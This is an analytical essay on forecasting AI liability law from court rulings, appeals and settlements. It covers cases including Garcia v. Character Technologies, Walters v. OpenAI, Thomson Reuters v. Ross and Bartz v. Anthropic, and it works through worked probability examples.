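### *Garcia* in the headlines

Some news reports kept the order's qualifications. *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* (Payne, 2025) said that Conway had rejected the free-speech argument "at least for now". *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide of Son* (Claims Journal, 2025) reported that the companies had failed to show at an early stage that free-speech protections barred the suit.

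The legal press was often less careful. *Judge: Product Suit Over Character.AI Proceeds* (Mealey's, 2025) reported that a chatbot is a product under Florida law, but Judge Conway had limited that ruling to defects in the app. It also reported that the chatbot's outputs "are not protected speech", which she had left undecided, and that Google's involvement "imputes liability to it", when she had ruled only that Google could be liable if Garcia's allegations proved true.

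Two law firms overstated the order in their headlines, Akin Gump in *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) and Morrison Foerster in *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Garcia's own lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project also overstated it, listing among their successes a ruling that the two founders were subject to the court's jurisdiction. In fact, Conway had let the founders raise their objection again after 90 days, once Garcia had had a chance to gather evidence on jurisdiction.

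According to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a POLITICO writer described Conway's opinion as AI's "Big Tobacco Moment". That phrase is a forecast about damages, which Conway had no reason to discuss.

Refusals like this one affect how many people sue. Goldman, a law professor, predicted in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the decision would encourage more plaintiffs' lawyers to bring cases. Goldman also thought they might overrun the AI industry, but raised the possibility that such interim wins offer "false hope". The prediction about filings has held up so far, though *Garcia* is surely not the only cause. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* describes numerous law firms building practices around AI suicide cases. More suits give appellate courts more chances to decide whether a chatbot is a product, so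 *Garcia* should raise Ana's estimate of the probability that one will do so by the end of 2028, even if it does little to change her view of how it will rule.

### A refusal that ended in a loss

Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights advocate in Georgia, brought what appears to be the first defamation suit over a chatbot's output. In May 2023 a journalist named Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a legal complaint and gave it a link. ChatGPT replied that it could not open the link, but after repeated attempts it produced a summary that accused Walters of embezzlement. Riehl established within an hour and a half that the accusation was false, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025).

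OpenAI moved to dismiss, arguing that ChatGPT is a tool and not a publisher and that the journalist had misused it. In January 2024 Judge Tracie Cason denied the motion in a one-page order that gave little explanation, as Law360's *OpenAI Must Face Defamation Suit From Ga. Radio Host* reported. A forecaster therefore could not have identified the ground of her ruling or judged whether it would recur. Sixteen months later she granted OpenAI summary judgment.

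The judge ruled on three grounds. The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact (Covington, *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI*, 2025). ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" Riehl that it sometimes gets facts wrong (quoted in MLex, *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed*, 2025). She also held that Walters had not shown OpenAI to be at fault and that he could not recover damages.

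Walters would probably have lost under almost any rule about chatbots and defamation, because the only person known to have read the false summary didn't believe it. Suppose a forecaster thought there was a 40% chance that courts would adopt a rule favoring plaintiffs in chatbot defamation cases. If a claim like his fails 90% of the time under that rule and 97% of the time under a rule favoring the companies, his loss lowers the forecast only to 38%.

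The reasoning about warnings matters more than the result because chatbot makers commonly warn users about errors. If other judges agreed that a warned reader can't reasonably take a false statement as fact, few people could sue over one. But the reader in Cason's case had been warned repeatedly and already knew about the lawsuit in question. A later judge could distinguish a case in which the reader knew nothing about the subject and believed the false statement. Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that won the case for OpenAI, calls the ruling "precedent-setting", though it came from a state trial court.

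*Walters* and *Garcia* also fit the pattern that selection models predict when defendants have more to lose. OpenAI fought *Walters*, where the facts strongly favored it, to judgment, while Character Technologies and Google settled *Garcia* after an early ruling went against them. A forecaster who looked only at final judgments would miss *Garcia*.

### Grounds that stay with one case

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI in September 2025, accusing it of stealing trade secrets by hiring xAI's engineers. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026. She thought the evidence might point to theft by former employees, but said xAI had sued the wrong party, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026). xAI tried again with a narrower complaint about one engineer, Xuechen Li. On June 15 Lin dismissed that too, and would not allow a third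 attempt. xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal secrets or that its engineers knew he might have, as Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) recounts.

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports the ground for dismissal most likely to recur, which is that asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. That could matter to any employer that recruits from a competitor, but the reasoning isn't specific to AI and has no bearing on who pays when a chatbot injures someone. Musk's other loss to OpenAI, over a missed filing deadline, doesn't bear on that question either, though a tally of OpenAI's wins and losses in court would count both.

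Procedural rulings in chatbot injury suits can be more misleading because the facts sound so relevant. When Judge Seeborg declined to pause the federal murder-suicide suit against OpenAI, Courthouse News ran the headline *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. But his five-page ruling rested on his doubt that the parallel state case would resolve the federal one, and he could have ruled the same way even if he thought the claims were hopeless.

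In October 2025 a federal magistrate judge in Texas allowed a child's strict liability and negligence claims against Character Technologies to resume because an arbitrator had found that they fell outside the arbitration clause (Mealey's, *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit*, 2025). The arbitrator's finding might help other users who agreed to the same terms, but it doesn't help predict whether courts will treat a chatbot as a product.

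Causation rulings may also be hard to apply to other cases. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), from a University of Minnesota law journal, predicts that negligence and wrongful death claims will depend heavily on the facts of each case. If a judge finds that a user had planned to kill himself before he ever opened the app, that finding will decide his family's suit but will be almost no help in predicting the next one.

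### The Florida State University motions

OpenAI's motions in the Florida State University shooting cases could produce a more useful ruling because they raise several grounds that would recur in other cases. According to Law360, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a product, that the company had no duty to warn, and that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information.

In *Garcia*, Conway found a duty of care because the companies had created a foreseeable risk, and the shooting victims' families can argue that OpenAI did too. But she excluded ideas and expressions from her product ruling, and the families' central complaint is that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan. To rely on that ruling, they would have to identify a defect in the app itself, such as a failure to detect dangerous users. They would also have to persuade the judge in their case to follow her.

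Ana can list the possible rulings and estimate their chances before the judge decides. If she waits, she may choose percentages that fit the headline. The figures below are invented and start from her 75% estimate that the first appellate opinion to decide the question will hold that a chatbot is, at least in part, a product.

| Ruling | Chance if the appellate answer will be yes | Chance if it will be no | Ana's new forecast |
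|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to dismiss, and holds that the app's design is a product | 30% | 15% | 86% |
| Refuses to dismiss, and leaves the product question for later | 40% | 35% | 77% |
| Dismisses over duty or free speech, without reaching the product question | 20% | 20% | 75% |
| Dismisses because ChatGPT is not a product | 10% | 30% | 50% |

On these figures, the most likely ruling would barely change her forecast. A dismissal on the ground that OpenAI owed no duty would be a major win for the company but wouldn't change her forecast at all. It would still matter to an insurer, because the same reasoning could protect chatbot makers in other suits over users' crimes.

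Ana would need new percentages for a product ruling in the coordinated San Francisco suits, which National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) lists as *In re: ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The judge there would apply California law. One ruling could settle the point for all twelve suits at the trial level, but Ana should update on it only once.

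## From a first ruling to an appeal

Trial judges will give the first answers to most questions about AI liability, and appellate courts will decide which of those answers become rules. A forecaster using a trial judge's ruling therefore needs to know how often such rulings survive appeal.

### Reversal rates

Eisenberg and Kevin Clermont, another law professor, studied appeals after federal civil trials. Defendants who had lost at trial won a reversal in about a third of their appeals, compared with about an eighth for plaintiffs who had lost.

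The gap is similar in state courts, though reversals are more common. *Plaintiphobia in State Courts?* (Eisenberg and Heise, 2009) followed 8,038 trials in 46 large counties and the 549 appeals that reached a conclusion. Appellate courts reversed 41.5% of the outcomes that defendants appealed and 21.5% of those that plaintiffs appealed. They reversed 33.7% of appealed jury trials and 27.5% of appealed trials before a judge. The follow-up, *Plaintiphobia in State Courts Redux?*, again attributes the gap partly to appellate judges' attitudes toward trial courts. On this account, appellate judges suspect juries of favoring injured people over companies and correct for that bias.

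In *Why do Plaintiffs Lose Appeals?*, Eisenberg and Farber offer two other explanations. One is that losing plaintiffs may appeal more readily than losing defendants, whatever the merits. But the National Center for State Courts' *Civil Trials on Appeal Part 1* found that plaintiffs and defendants appealed state trials from 2001 at similar rates.

The other explanation does not require bias. Suppose plaintiffs deserve to win 30 of 100 trials, and trial courts wrongly decide 10% of the cases each side deserves to win. Plaintiffs will win 27 of the 30 cases they deserve to win and 7 of the 70 they don't. If every loser appeals and appellate courts correct every mistake, defendants will overturn 7 of their 34 losses, or 21%, while plaintiffs will overturn 3 of their 66, or 5%. Defendants' appeals succeed more than four times as often, even though trial courts made mistakes at the same rate in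 both directions.

If appellate judges distrust juries, a chatbot company that loses a jury verdict has a good chance on appeal even when the verdict was sound. If the gap comes from weak claims, the company's chance depends on how strong the plaintiff's claim was.

### Which rulings reach an appellate court

Of the 8,038 state trials, 549 (about 7%) led to a concluded appeal. Appellate courts reversed about 2% of all the trial outcomes and 41.5% of those that defendants appealed. Neither figure is the share they would have reversed if they had reviewed every trial.

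The loser decides whether to appeal, and appeals are expensive, so losers mostly appeal rulings they think could be overturned. Suppose an appellate court would overturn 15 of 100 verdicts for plaintiffs. If defendants appeal 30 of the 100, including 12 of those 15, the reversal rate on appeal will be 40%.

Settlements also keep some cases from being decided on appeal. A chatbot company with hundreds of pending suits has the most reason to settle after a bad ruling that an appellate court would probably uphold. The companies' record on appeal, like their record at trial, will therefore make the law look more favorable to them than it is.

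A further problem is that most of these appeals followed trials, and appellate courts defer to juries and trial judges on the facts. If a jury finds that a warning was inadequate, the appellate court will usually let that finding stand. But whether a chatbot is a product is largely a question of law, which appellate judges decide without deferring to the trial court.

A forecaster would ideally know how often trial judges' rulings on new legal questions match the eventual appellate answer, including rulings that were never appealed. Nobody has measured this for AI. If the share were 70%, a ruling that a chatbot is a product would raise the forecast that an appellate court will hold the same from 40% to 61%, compared with 52% after an ordinary refusal to dismiss. That would still leave a 39% chance that the appellate court disagrees.

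### How Ross copied Westlaw

*Thomson Reuters* is the only AI case so far to have gone from a first ruling on fair use to a precedent. The founders of Ross Intelligence wanted lawyers to be able to type a question in plain language and get back the relevant passages from court opinions. As Montgomery-Reeves (2026) recounts in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, the company had about ten million opinions, which are not under copyright, but its software needed examples of good answers to learn from.

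Thomson Reuters' research service, Westlaw, contains many such examples. Its editors write headnotes, short statements of the points of law in an opinion, and link each one to the passage it came from. Ross hired LegalEase to write about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages labeled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame their questions, and the "great" passage was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. As a result, Ross's software was partly learning matches that Westlaw's editors had already made.

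Thomson Reuters sued in 2020. The trial judge was Stephanos Bibas of the Third Circuit, sitting temporarily in a Delaware trial court. In 2023 he denied most of the motions for summary judgment and left fair use to a jury. Then he postponed the trial four days before it was due to start and invited both sides to file their motions again, according to Mondaq's *AI Training, Fair Use and the Burdens of Being First*.

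In February 2025 Bibas reversed himself on two questions and acknowledged that he had been wrong (Bibas, 2025).

One question was whether the headnotes were original enough for copyright. Bibas now thought they were, because choosing which point of law to take from an opinion and how to phrase it was creative enough to protect. Ross's own expert had identified 2,830 headnotes that the memo questions closely resembled, even though those questions differed from the text of the opinions. Bibas compared them one by one and found that no reasonable juror could deny that 2,243 of the headnotes had been copied.

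The other was fair use, which depends on four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much was taken, and the effect on the market. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* describes how Bibas applied them. The nature of the headnotes favored Ross because they involve little creativity. The amount taken also favored Ross because its users never saw a headnote. But the purpose favored Thomson Reuters because Ross had copied the headnotes to build a competing tool. The effect on the market, which Bibas thought mattered most, also favored Thomson Reuters. He counted harm to Westlaw and to a potential market for AI training data.

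Mondaq calls this a near-total reversal. The same judge reached different conclusions on much the same evidence in under two years. A forecaster who had raised the odds of fair use because of the 2023 ruling would have had to undo that increase before any appellate court was involved.

### The appeal

Losing parties in federal court usually have to wait until the end of a case to appeal. An exception lets a trial judge certify a question for early appeal if it could decide much of the case and there is substantial ground for disagreement about the answer. The appellate court can still refuse to hear the appeal. Judge Conway refused to allow an early appeal in *Garcia*, but Judge Bibas agreed to one at the request of both parties. He asked the Third Circuit whether the headnotes and Westlaw's numbering system were original, and whether Ross's use was fair.

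An early appeal should make a forecaster less confident that a ruling will survive, because the trial judge has said that reasonable lawyers could disagree with it. In this case, forecasters had to weigh that against the fact that the panel was, unusually, reviewing a colleague's ruling.

Ross argued that the headnotes couldn't be copyrighted and that its use had "radically promoted scientific progress", and put the copying at about 25,000 of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes (Law360's *Westlaw Notes Uncopyrightable, AI Company Tells 3rd Circ* (2025)). Thomson Reuters answered that Ross could have trained its software on the opinions it already had, and had gone to LegalEase only after Thomson Reuters refused it a license (Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model* (2026)). LexisNexis, Westlaw's main competitor, sided with Thomson Reuters and warned that publishers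 would stop writing headnotes if competitors could copy them freely (the Copyright Alliance's *Amicus Briefs in 'Thomson Reuters v. Ross' Case*).

At the hearing in June 2026, Ross's lawyer told the panel that the decision put "the core technology of the AI revolution" in question. He also argued that *ASTM v. UpCodes*, which the court had decided two months earlier in a dispute over building standards, required a reversal (Third Circuit, 2026). But Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* described meaningful skepticism from the judges that a system serving the same end function as the original could be fair use, and Stevens & Lee also thought the panel looked skeptical. Forecasters should have raised their probability of a Thomson Reuters win that day.

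The court affirmed on September 29, 2026, calling the dispute an ordinary copyright case and not one about the future of legal AI. It held that the headnotes had "a creative spark" even though Westlaw tells its editors to generally follow the language of the opinions they summarize. On fair use, it stressed that Ross had wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and had used the headnotes for "a highly similar purpose". Ross ran advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw at similar prices, its executives hoped it would replace Westlaw, and some law firms switched. Before the appeal, Ross had stopped disputing that LegalEase had copied headnotes and that Ross was responsible for the copying. The court treated Ross's challenge to the numbering system as abandoned.

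The ruling isn't quite settled. The court gave Ross until November 3 to seek a rehearing (PayAuthors, *Third Circuit gives ROSS Intelligence until Nov. 3 to seek rehearing*, 2026). Ross then asked the full court to take the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question" (Law360, *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*). News searches in early December found no decision on the request. Full-court rehearings are rare, but in the Third Circuit granting one vacates the panel's opinion.

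Ross also reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review the case (PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review* (2026)). In five of that court's best-known fair-use cases, *Sony*, *Harper & Row*, *Campbell*, *Google v. Oracle* and *Warhol*, the appeals court had overturned the trial court on fair use, and in four of them the Supreme Court then overturned the appeals court. These cases overstate how often fair-use rulings are reversed, because the Court picks cases where judges have disagreed. The Third Circuit agreed with Bibas's final answer, so *Thomson Reuters* is a less likely candidate for review.

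### Two readings of the ruling

Authors Alliance, a nonprofit for authors who want their work to be widely available, says in the subtitle of *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court "Gets Merger Wrong and Does a Disservice to Fair Use". Merger is the rule that if a fact or idea can be expressed in only a few ways, nobody can own those expressions. Bibas had refused to apply it because there are many ways to state a point of law. Authors Alliance replied in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2025) that he had misunderstood the rule, and that the headnotes it could see were copied from opinions or were basic paraphrases of them. The objection has some force, because almost any sentence can be reworded. If a few alternative wordings were enough to rule out merger, it would hardly ever apply.

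The Copyright Alliance draws a broader lesson. When Bibas ruled, its *First of Its Kind Decision Finds AI Training Is Not Fair Use* acknowledged that Ross's technology differed from generative AI and said only that the ruling could have implications for other cases. After the appeal, Madigan's headline warned generative AI companies.

The two groups are partly arguing about different things. If the Authors Alliance is right about merger, the mistake concerns short summaries of public documents, which are far less original than novels and news articles. A forecaster interested in chatbots can set this dispute aside, because the fair use ruling is the part that could carry over. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that the court made a point of saying this wasn't a generative AI case, but that copyright lawyers expected tests of its reasoning almost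 immediately.

Mondaq makes a good case for taking the broader reading seriously, at least for Bibas's version of the reasoning. Many of his findings, most clearly the one on the potential market for training data, didn't depend on what kind of AI Ross had built. If a copyright owner can show harm because a developer didn't buy a license to train, nearly every owner suing a chatbot company can make the same argument. The argument can be circular, though, since a license is only worth buying if the law requires one.

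The first appellate ruling on AI training seems to justify raising a forecast about chatbots by a few percentage points. Suppose a forecaster thought there was a 40% chance that courts would end up rejecting fair use for training generative models. Ross was likely to lose either way, because it had copied from a company it was trying to replace. She might put the chance of its losing at 85% if courts are heading toward that rule and 65% if they aren't. The ruling then raises her forecast to 47%. The earlier calculation, which treated the ruling as one more case alongside ten imaginary ones, gave 45%, though both figures rest on guesses.

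### Why Ross came first

The first case to reach an appellate court is rarely typical. Sag (2025) noted in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* that Ross was bankrupt and that its technology was "decidedly niche". Thomson Reuters spent six years on the case, though it can't have expected much money from a defunct start-up.

Thomson Reuters did have reason to want a rule. It was what lawyers call a repeat player, a party that expects many similar disputes and so cares about the rule as well as the result. It sells access to its headnotes and has trained its own AI search tool on them, so a ruling that competitors could copy them for training would have hurt it far more than Ross did. Ross was also a convenient opponent because it had copied closely and advertised itself as a replacement.

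Ross had no customers left to lose and no other AI suits that a loss on appeal could hurt. A company like OpenAI, with many other suits pending, might have paid to settle rather than let an appellate court rule on such unfavorable facts.

The opposite is likely in chatbot injury suits, because there the developer is the repeat player. The first copyright precedent may therefore favor plaintiffs somewhat more than the law as a whole does, and the first injury precedent may favor defendants somewhat more.

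### *Kadrey v. Meta*

A side can also lose a case and still gain a legal theory that helps it. In June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that Meta's use of thirteen authors' books to train its Llama model was fair use. He did so only because the authors "made the wrong arguments", according to Bloomberg Industry Group's *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (2026). He thought they should have argued market dilution. A model trained on novels can produce millions of new ones, which may compete with the originals and cut their sales even if none of them copies anything. Chhabria said it "can't be right" that training such a model is fair use just because the competition isn't itself infringing.

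Meta won despite this theory, so the passage is dicta. The judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* had rejected much the same argument two days earlier. But the next group of plaintiffs could learn from the passage what evidence to collect. An appeal in *Kadrey* might not settle the question either, because an appellate court could agree that the evidence was too thin without ruling on the theory.

Bloomberg Industry Group reports that the dilution theory doesn't really apply in *Thomson Reuters*, because Ross's software wrote nothing that could flood a market. Ross competed with Westlaw by offering the same service. The most important question about harm from generative AI, whether dilution counts, therefore had no appellate answer when the Third Circuit ruled.

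### The New York motions

That question is now before Judge Stein in Manhattan, in the suits by *The New York Times* and others. In one of the motions filed in September 2026, Microsoft defended the training of the model behind its Copilot assistant (Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*). The Justice Department supported the companies, telling Stein that training on copyrighted texts shouldn't expose developers to broad liability (Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*). The news organizations replied that the companies want to copy entire articles freely (Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*).

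In early November, OpenAI quoted 20 supporting briefs, several of which attack the market dilution theory (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The publishers were claiming infringement of 10.8 million works. No ruling had been reported by early December.

Stein could decide for either side or, like Bibas in 2023, leave the question to a jury. His choice will affect whether an appellate court hears the case. The law sets a minimum award of $750 for each infringed work if the owner chooses a fixed sum over proving its losses. For 10.8 million works, the minimum would be $8.1 billion, though many of them may not qualify for a separate award. If OpenAI lost, it would therefore be under great pressure to settle. If the publishers lost, they would risk less by appealing, and the *Times* has as much reason to want a precedent as Thomson Reuters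 did.

Suppose Stein is equally likely to rule for either side, and an appellate court would decide the case 80% of the time if the publishers lose but only 40% of the time if OpenAI loses. Two-thirds of appellate rulings would then be reviews of a win for OpenAI. If the appellate court reverses a third of the time either way, the publishers would win 44% of the cases that reach a first appellate ruling, even though they had an even chance before Stein.

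The one-eighth reversal rate for plaintiffs in federal court would be too low for this calculation because it comes from appeals after trials, whereas appellate judges review a summary judgment without deferring to the trial judge. The 40% is the weakest assumption. OpenAI might want a ruling badly enough to appeal a loss, and if it were as likely to appeal as the publishers, the publishers' chance would return to 50%.

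## Reading settlements

If Judge Stein rules against OpenAI and the company then settles with the publishers, the amount will probably be the most widely reported number in AI law. It will be evidence of what each side expected from a court, but inferring those expectations takes some arithmetic and facts that news reports often leave out. A large settlement would not prove that training on copyrighted text is illegal, though many people will take it as proof.

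### Working backward from a payment

Suppose a chatbot user sues a developer for $10 million. A trial would cost each side $500,000 more than a settlement. The user thinks she has a 30% chance of winning, and the developer thinks she has a 25% chance.

As in Priest and Klein's model, the user will accept no less than her average winnings minus the costs she saves by settling, or $2.5 million. The developer will pay no more than its average loss plus the costs it saves, or $3 million. They can settle for any amount in between.

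An outsider sees only the payment and has to reason in the other direction. If *X* is the payment, *J* the award at stake, and *c* the cost each side saves by avoiding a trial, then

user's estimate of her chance ≤ (*X* + *c*)/*J*

developer's estimate of her chance ≥ (*X* − *c*)/*J*

If they settle for $2.75 million, the user thought her chance was at most 32.5%, and the developer thought it was at least 22.5%. Those are the only limits the payment sets. Both would still have been willing to settle if she had rated her chance at 5% and the developer had rated it at 90%. The outsider can put the chance between 22.5% and 32.5% only if she has reason to think the two sides roughly agreed.

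The result is also sensitive to *J*, which is rarely the figure in the complaint. If both sides expected a winning user to receive $4 million instead of $10 million, the same payment would imply that the user had a 56% to 81% chance of winning.

The formula assumes that neither side minds risk, but many injured people do. Klerman and Lee point out the same simplification in Priest and Klein's version. If the user prefers a certain $1.5 million to a 30% chance of $10 million, she may settle for $1.5 million, and an outsider using the formula would wrongly conclude that she put her chance of winning at no more than 20%.

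### The price of avoiding a precedent

Now suppose the developer faces twenty other similar suits, each for $10 million. Losing the first suit would raise its chance of losing each of the others from 25% to 45%. That adds 20% of $200 million, or $40 million, to the expected cost of losing the first suit.

The user's minimum is still $2.5 million. The developer's maximum is now 25% of $50 million plus the $500,000 in costs, or $13 million. The developer could rationally pay her entire $10 million claim even if it believed it had a 75% chance of winning.

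If the other suits are included, such a payment implies only that the developer put the user's chance of winning at 19% or more. The simple formula, which leaves those suits out, implies 95% or more, and a reporter would probably describe the payment as a capitulation. The developer would pay at most $10 million of the $13 million to keep a court from ruling. How much of that $10 million the user gets depends on whether her lawyer knows about the other suits and bargains accordingly.

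The law professor Marc Galanter described this behavior in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), which made "repeat player" a standard term. He contrasted repeat players with "one-shotters", who go to court once and care only about the result. He expected repeat players to settle cases that might produce an unfavorable rule and fight those likely to produce a favorable one. One-shotters have little use for a favorable rule, so they will give up the chance of one for money.

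The pattern is the same when the arithmetic includes the benefit of winning. Suppose a win in the first suit would save the developer $10 million in the others because some plaintiffs would give up. The table assumes that both sides agree on the user's chance of winning.

| User's chance of winning | Least she will accept | Most the developer would pay if this were its only suit | Most it will pay with twenty others pending | Result with others pending |
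|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Any payment | $1 million | Nothing | Trial, unless she drops the suit |
| 25% | $2 million | $3 million | $5.5 million | Settlement |
| 60% | $5.5 million | $6.5 million | $26.5 million | Settlement |

If its chance of losing is below about 16%, the developer would rather have a ruling than a settlement that costs it nothing. The company's payments alone would suggest that the law was turning against it, and its judgments alone would suggest the opposite.

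Reputation, which Galanter also counted among what repeat players protect, is one of two things that bring the payments back down. If a publicly known payment would encourage other plaintiffs to hold out for more, and this would cost the developer $6 million, the most the developer would pay falls from $13 million to $7 million. Keeping the terms confidential can restore the higher figure, so the payments most inflated by fear of a precedent are also the least likely to become public.

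The other is a plaintiff who wants the precedent too. Law firms with many chatbot suits have that interest, but the client decides whether to settle, and a family offered a life-changing sum has no duty to refuse it to help strangers. Organizations such as Thomson Reuters, which are both the plaintiff and the repeat player, can refuse more easily.

### When payments do track the odds

Settlements are still useful evidence, because the lawyers who negotiate them have usually read the documents and watched the judge, and their clients' money is at stake. Few outside observers know as much. In the New York closing statements, payments in ordinary injury suits roughly matched what plaintiffs could have expected at trial.

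Such suits mostly don't have the complication in the last example, because one person's claim for a broken leg has little effect on the value of the next person's. A payment is a good guide to the two sides' shared expectations when the defendant has little to lose beyond the award, both sides have seen the important evidence, and the amount is public. It's a much better guide when there are dozens of comparable payments, because differences in bargaining skill and attitudes to risk partly cancel out.

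AI injury suits don't yet meet these conditions, but a change in payments could still be informative. Suppose suits like the $10 million one typically settle for $2.75 million before an appellate ruling and $4.25 million after it. If each suit's outcome affects only that suit, the increase suggests that both sides now rate plaintiffs' chances about 15 points higher. If the developer is paying the most it would accept and each loss would cost it $40 million beyond the judgment, a rise of three points would explain the same increase.

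### Character.AI and Google

In January 2026, Character Technologies, its two founders and Google settled *Garcia* and four other suits in New York, Colorado and Texas, KEYT reported. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agreement was "in principle", that the companies disclosed no amounts, and that the court filings contained no admission of liability. Judge Conway dismissed *Garcia* on January 7. The parties then had 90 days to finalize the agreement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), which calls the agreement a landmark.

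Without an amount, the formulas give no bounds. Even a leaked figure would be hard to interpret, because nobody outside the negotiations knows which defendant paid, and the defendants were in very different positions. Google had paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to license some of Character.AI's technology and rehire the founders, and it had its own chatbot to protect, while Character Technologies was losing money.

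The timing is more informative. The settlement came seven and a half months after Conway's order and almost six months after she refused to allow an immediate appeal, so the companies probably could not have had her product ruling reviewed without first going to trial. *Character AI, Google avoid risks by settling US case over chatbot safety* (Miller, 2026) contrasted them with the social media companies, which were then preparing to fight similar claims before a jury. Meta has since settled one such case during jury selection, as Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial* reported. The decision to settle is equally consistent with a fear of losing on appeal and a fear of jurors hearing about a 14-year-old's death.

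The five suits are also closer to one piece of evidence than to five, because Matthew Bergman of the Social Media Victims Law Center represented the plaintiffs in all of them. The center told Legal Newsline that by January 13 it had settled every claim it had filed against the companies on behalf of children.

After Conway's order, the forecaster put the probability that appellate courts will treat chatbots as at least partly products at 60%, up from 40%. She might think the facts were so unfavorable that companies in this position would settle 80% of the time if appellate courts were going to rule that way, and 70% of the time if they weren't. The settlement would then raise her forecast only to 63%.

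It should have had a larger effect on her estimate of whether an appellate court would decide the question at all. If there had been twenty suits, each with an independent 2% chance of producing an appellate ruling by her deadline, the chance of at least one ruling would have been 33%. Without the five settled suits, it would have been 26%, and probably lower because *Garcia* was further along than most. New suits against OpenAI have since more than replaced the five that settled.

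### What the bankruptcy adds

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The filing and this explanation are not enough to conclude that the settlements were ruinous or that chatbot liability can destroy a company.

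The company's finances suggest a simpler explanation. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports figures that the news site 404 Media took from the chief executive's court declaration. The company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026, about $7 million a month, while its revenue from all sources had never exceeded $5.3 million a month. The company says legal costs contributed to the failure, but it would have been losing money without them.

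The bankruptcy matters more for what happens next. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* put the debts at more than $50 million. On December 2, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) announced a buyer for the company's platform and a $20 million sale to Disney, mainly of a license to its technology. Faisal's *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (2026) reported that the platform bid was worth over $32 million, but only $24.7 million of that was cash. The two deals would bring in about $45 million in cash, before the costs of the bankruptcy. Both still needed the court's approval at a hearing on December 7 and 8.

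If Character Technologies still owed the families money when it filed for bankruptcy, the families would have to claim it alongside the other creditors and might receive only part of it, unless Google or an insurer was responsible for the payment. Payout forecasts should therefore distinguish the amount a defendant agrees to pay from the amount it pays.

The private settlements also left the states free to act. *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that on October 14 a coalition of attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that any sale had to address child safety and privacy, and reserved the right to object. Their notice cited a complaint Kentucky had already filed. Bankruptcy pauses private suits, but states can generally keep enforcing consumer protection and safety laws, though not collect money judgments. Courts also often let buyers in such sales take the assets free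 of the old company's debts. So any further rulings about Character.AI are more likely to come from a state's suit than a family's, and may concern deception instead of product liability.

### *Bartz v. Anthropic*

*Bartz* is easier to interpret because the amount, the list of books and the rulings that preceded the settlement are all public. Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for using their books to train its Claude models. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate libraries, and it later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages.

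On June 23, 2025, Judge William Alsup of the federal trial court in San Francisco ruled on these acts separately. He held that training the models was fair use and called it "exceedingly transformative". He held that scanning the purchased books was also fair use, because Anthropic had replaced each paper copy with a digital one. But he held that fair use did not excuse downloading pirated books to build a permanent library, even if Anthropic later trained on some of them. He ordered a trial on the pirated copies and the resulting damages.

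On July 17 he certified a class, which allowed the three authors to sue on behalf of other copyright owners. The class covered books from two of the pirate libraries, LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror, that had a standard book number and a copyright registered in time. He refused to certify classes for the scanned books or for a third pirated collection, Books3.

Class certification greatly increased the potential damages, though the law of fair use had not changed in the 24 days between the two rulings. Statutory damages range from $750 to $30,000 a work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. If the three authors had ten books between them, they could have won at most $1.5 million. The final class list had about 482,000 books, which put the minimum at about $362 million and the theoretical maximum at about $72 billion.

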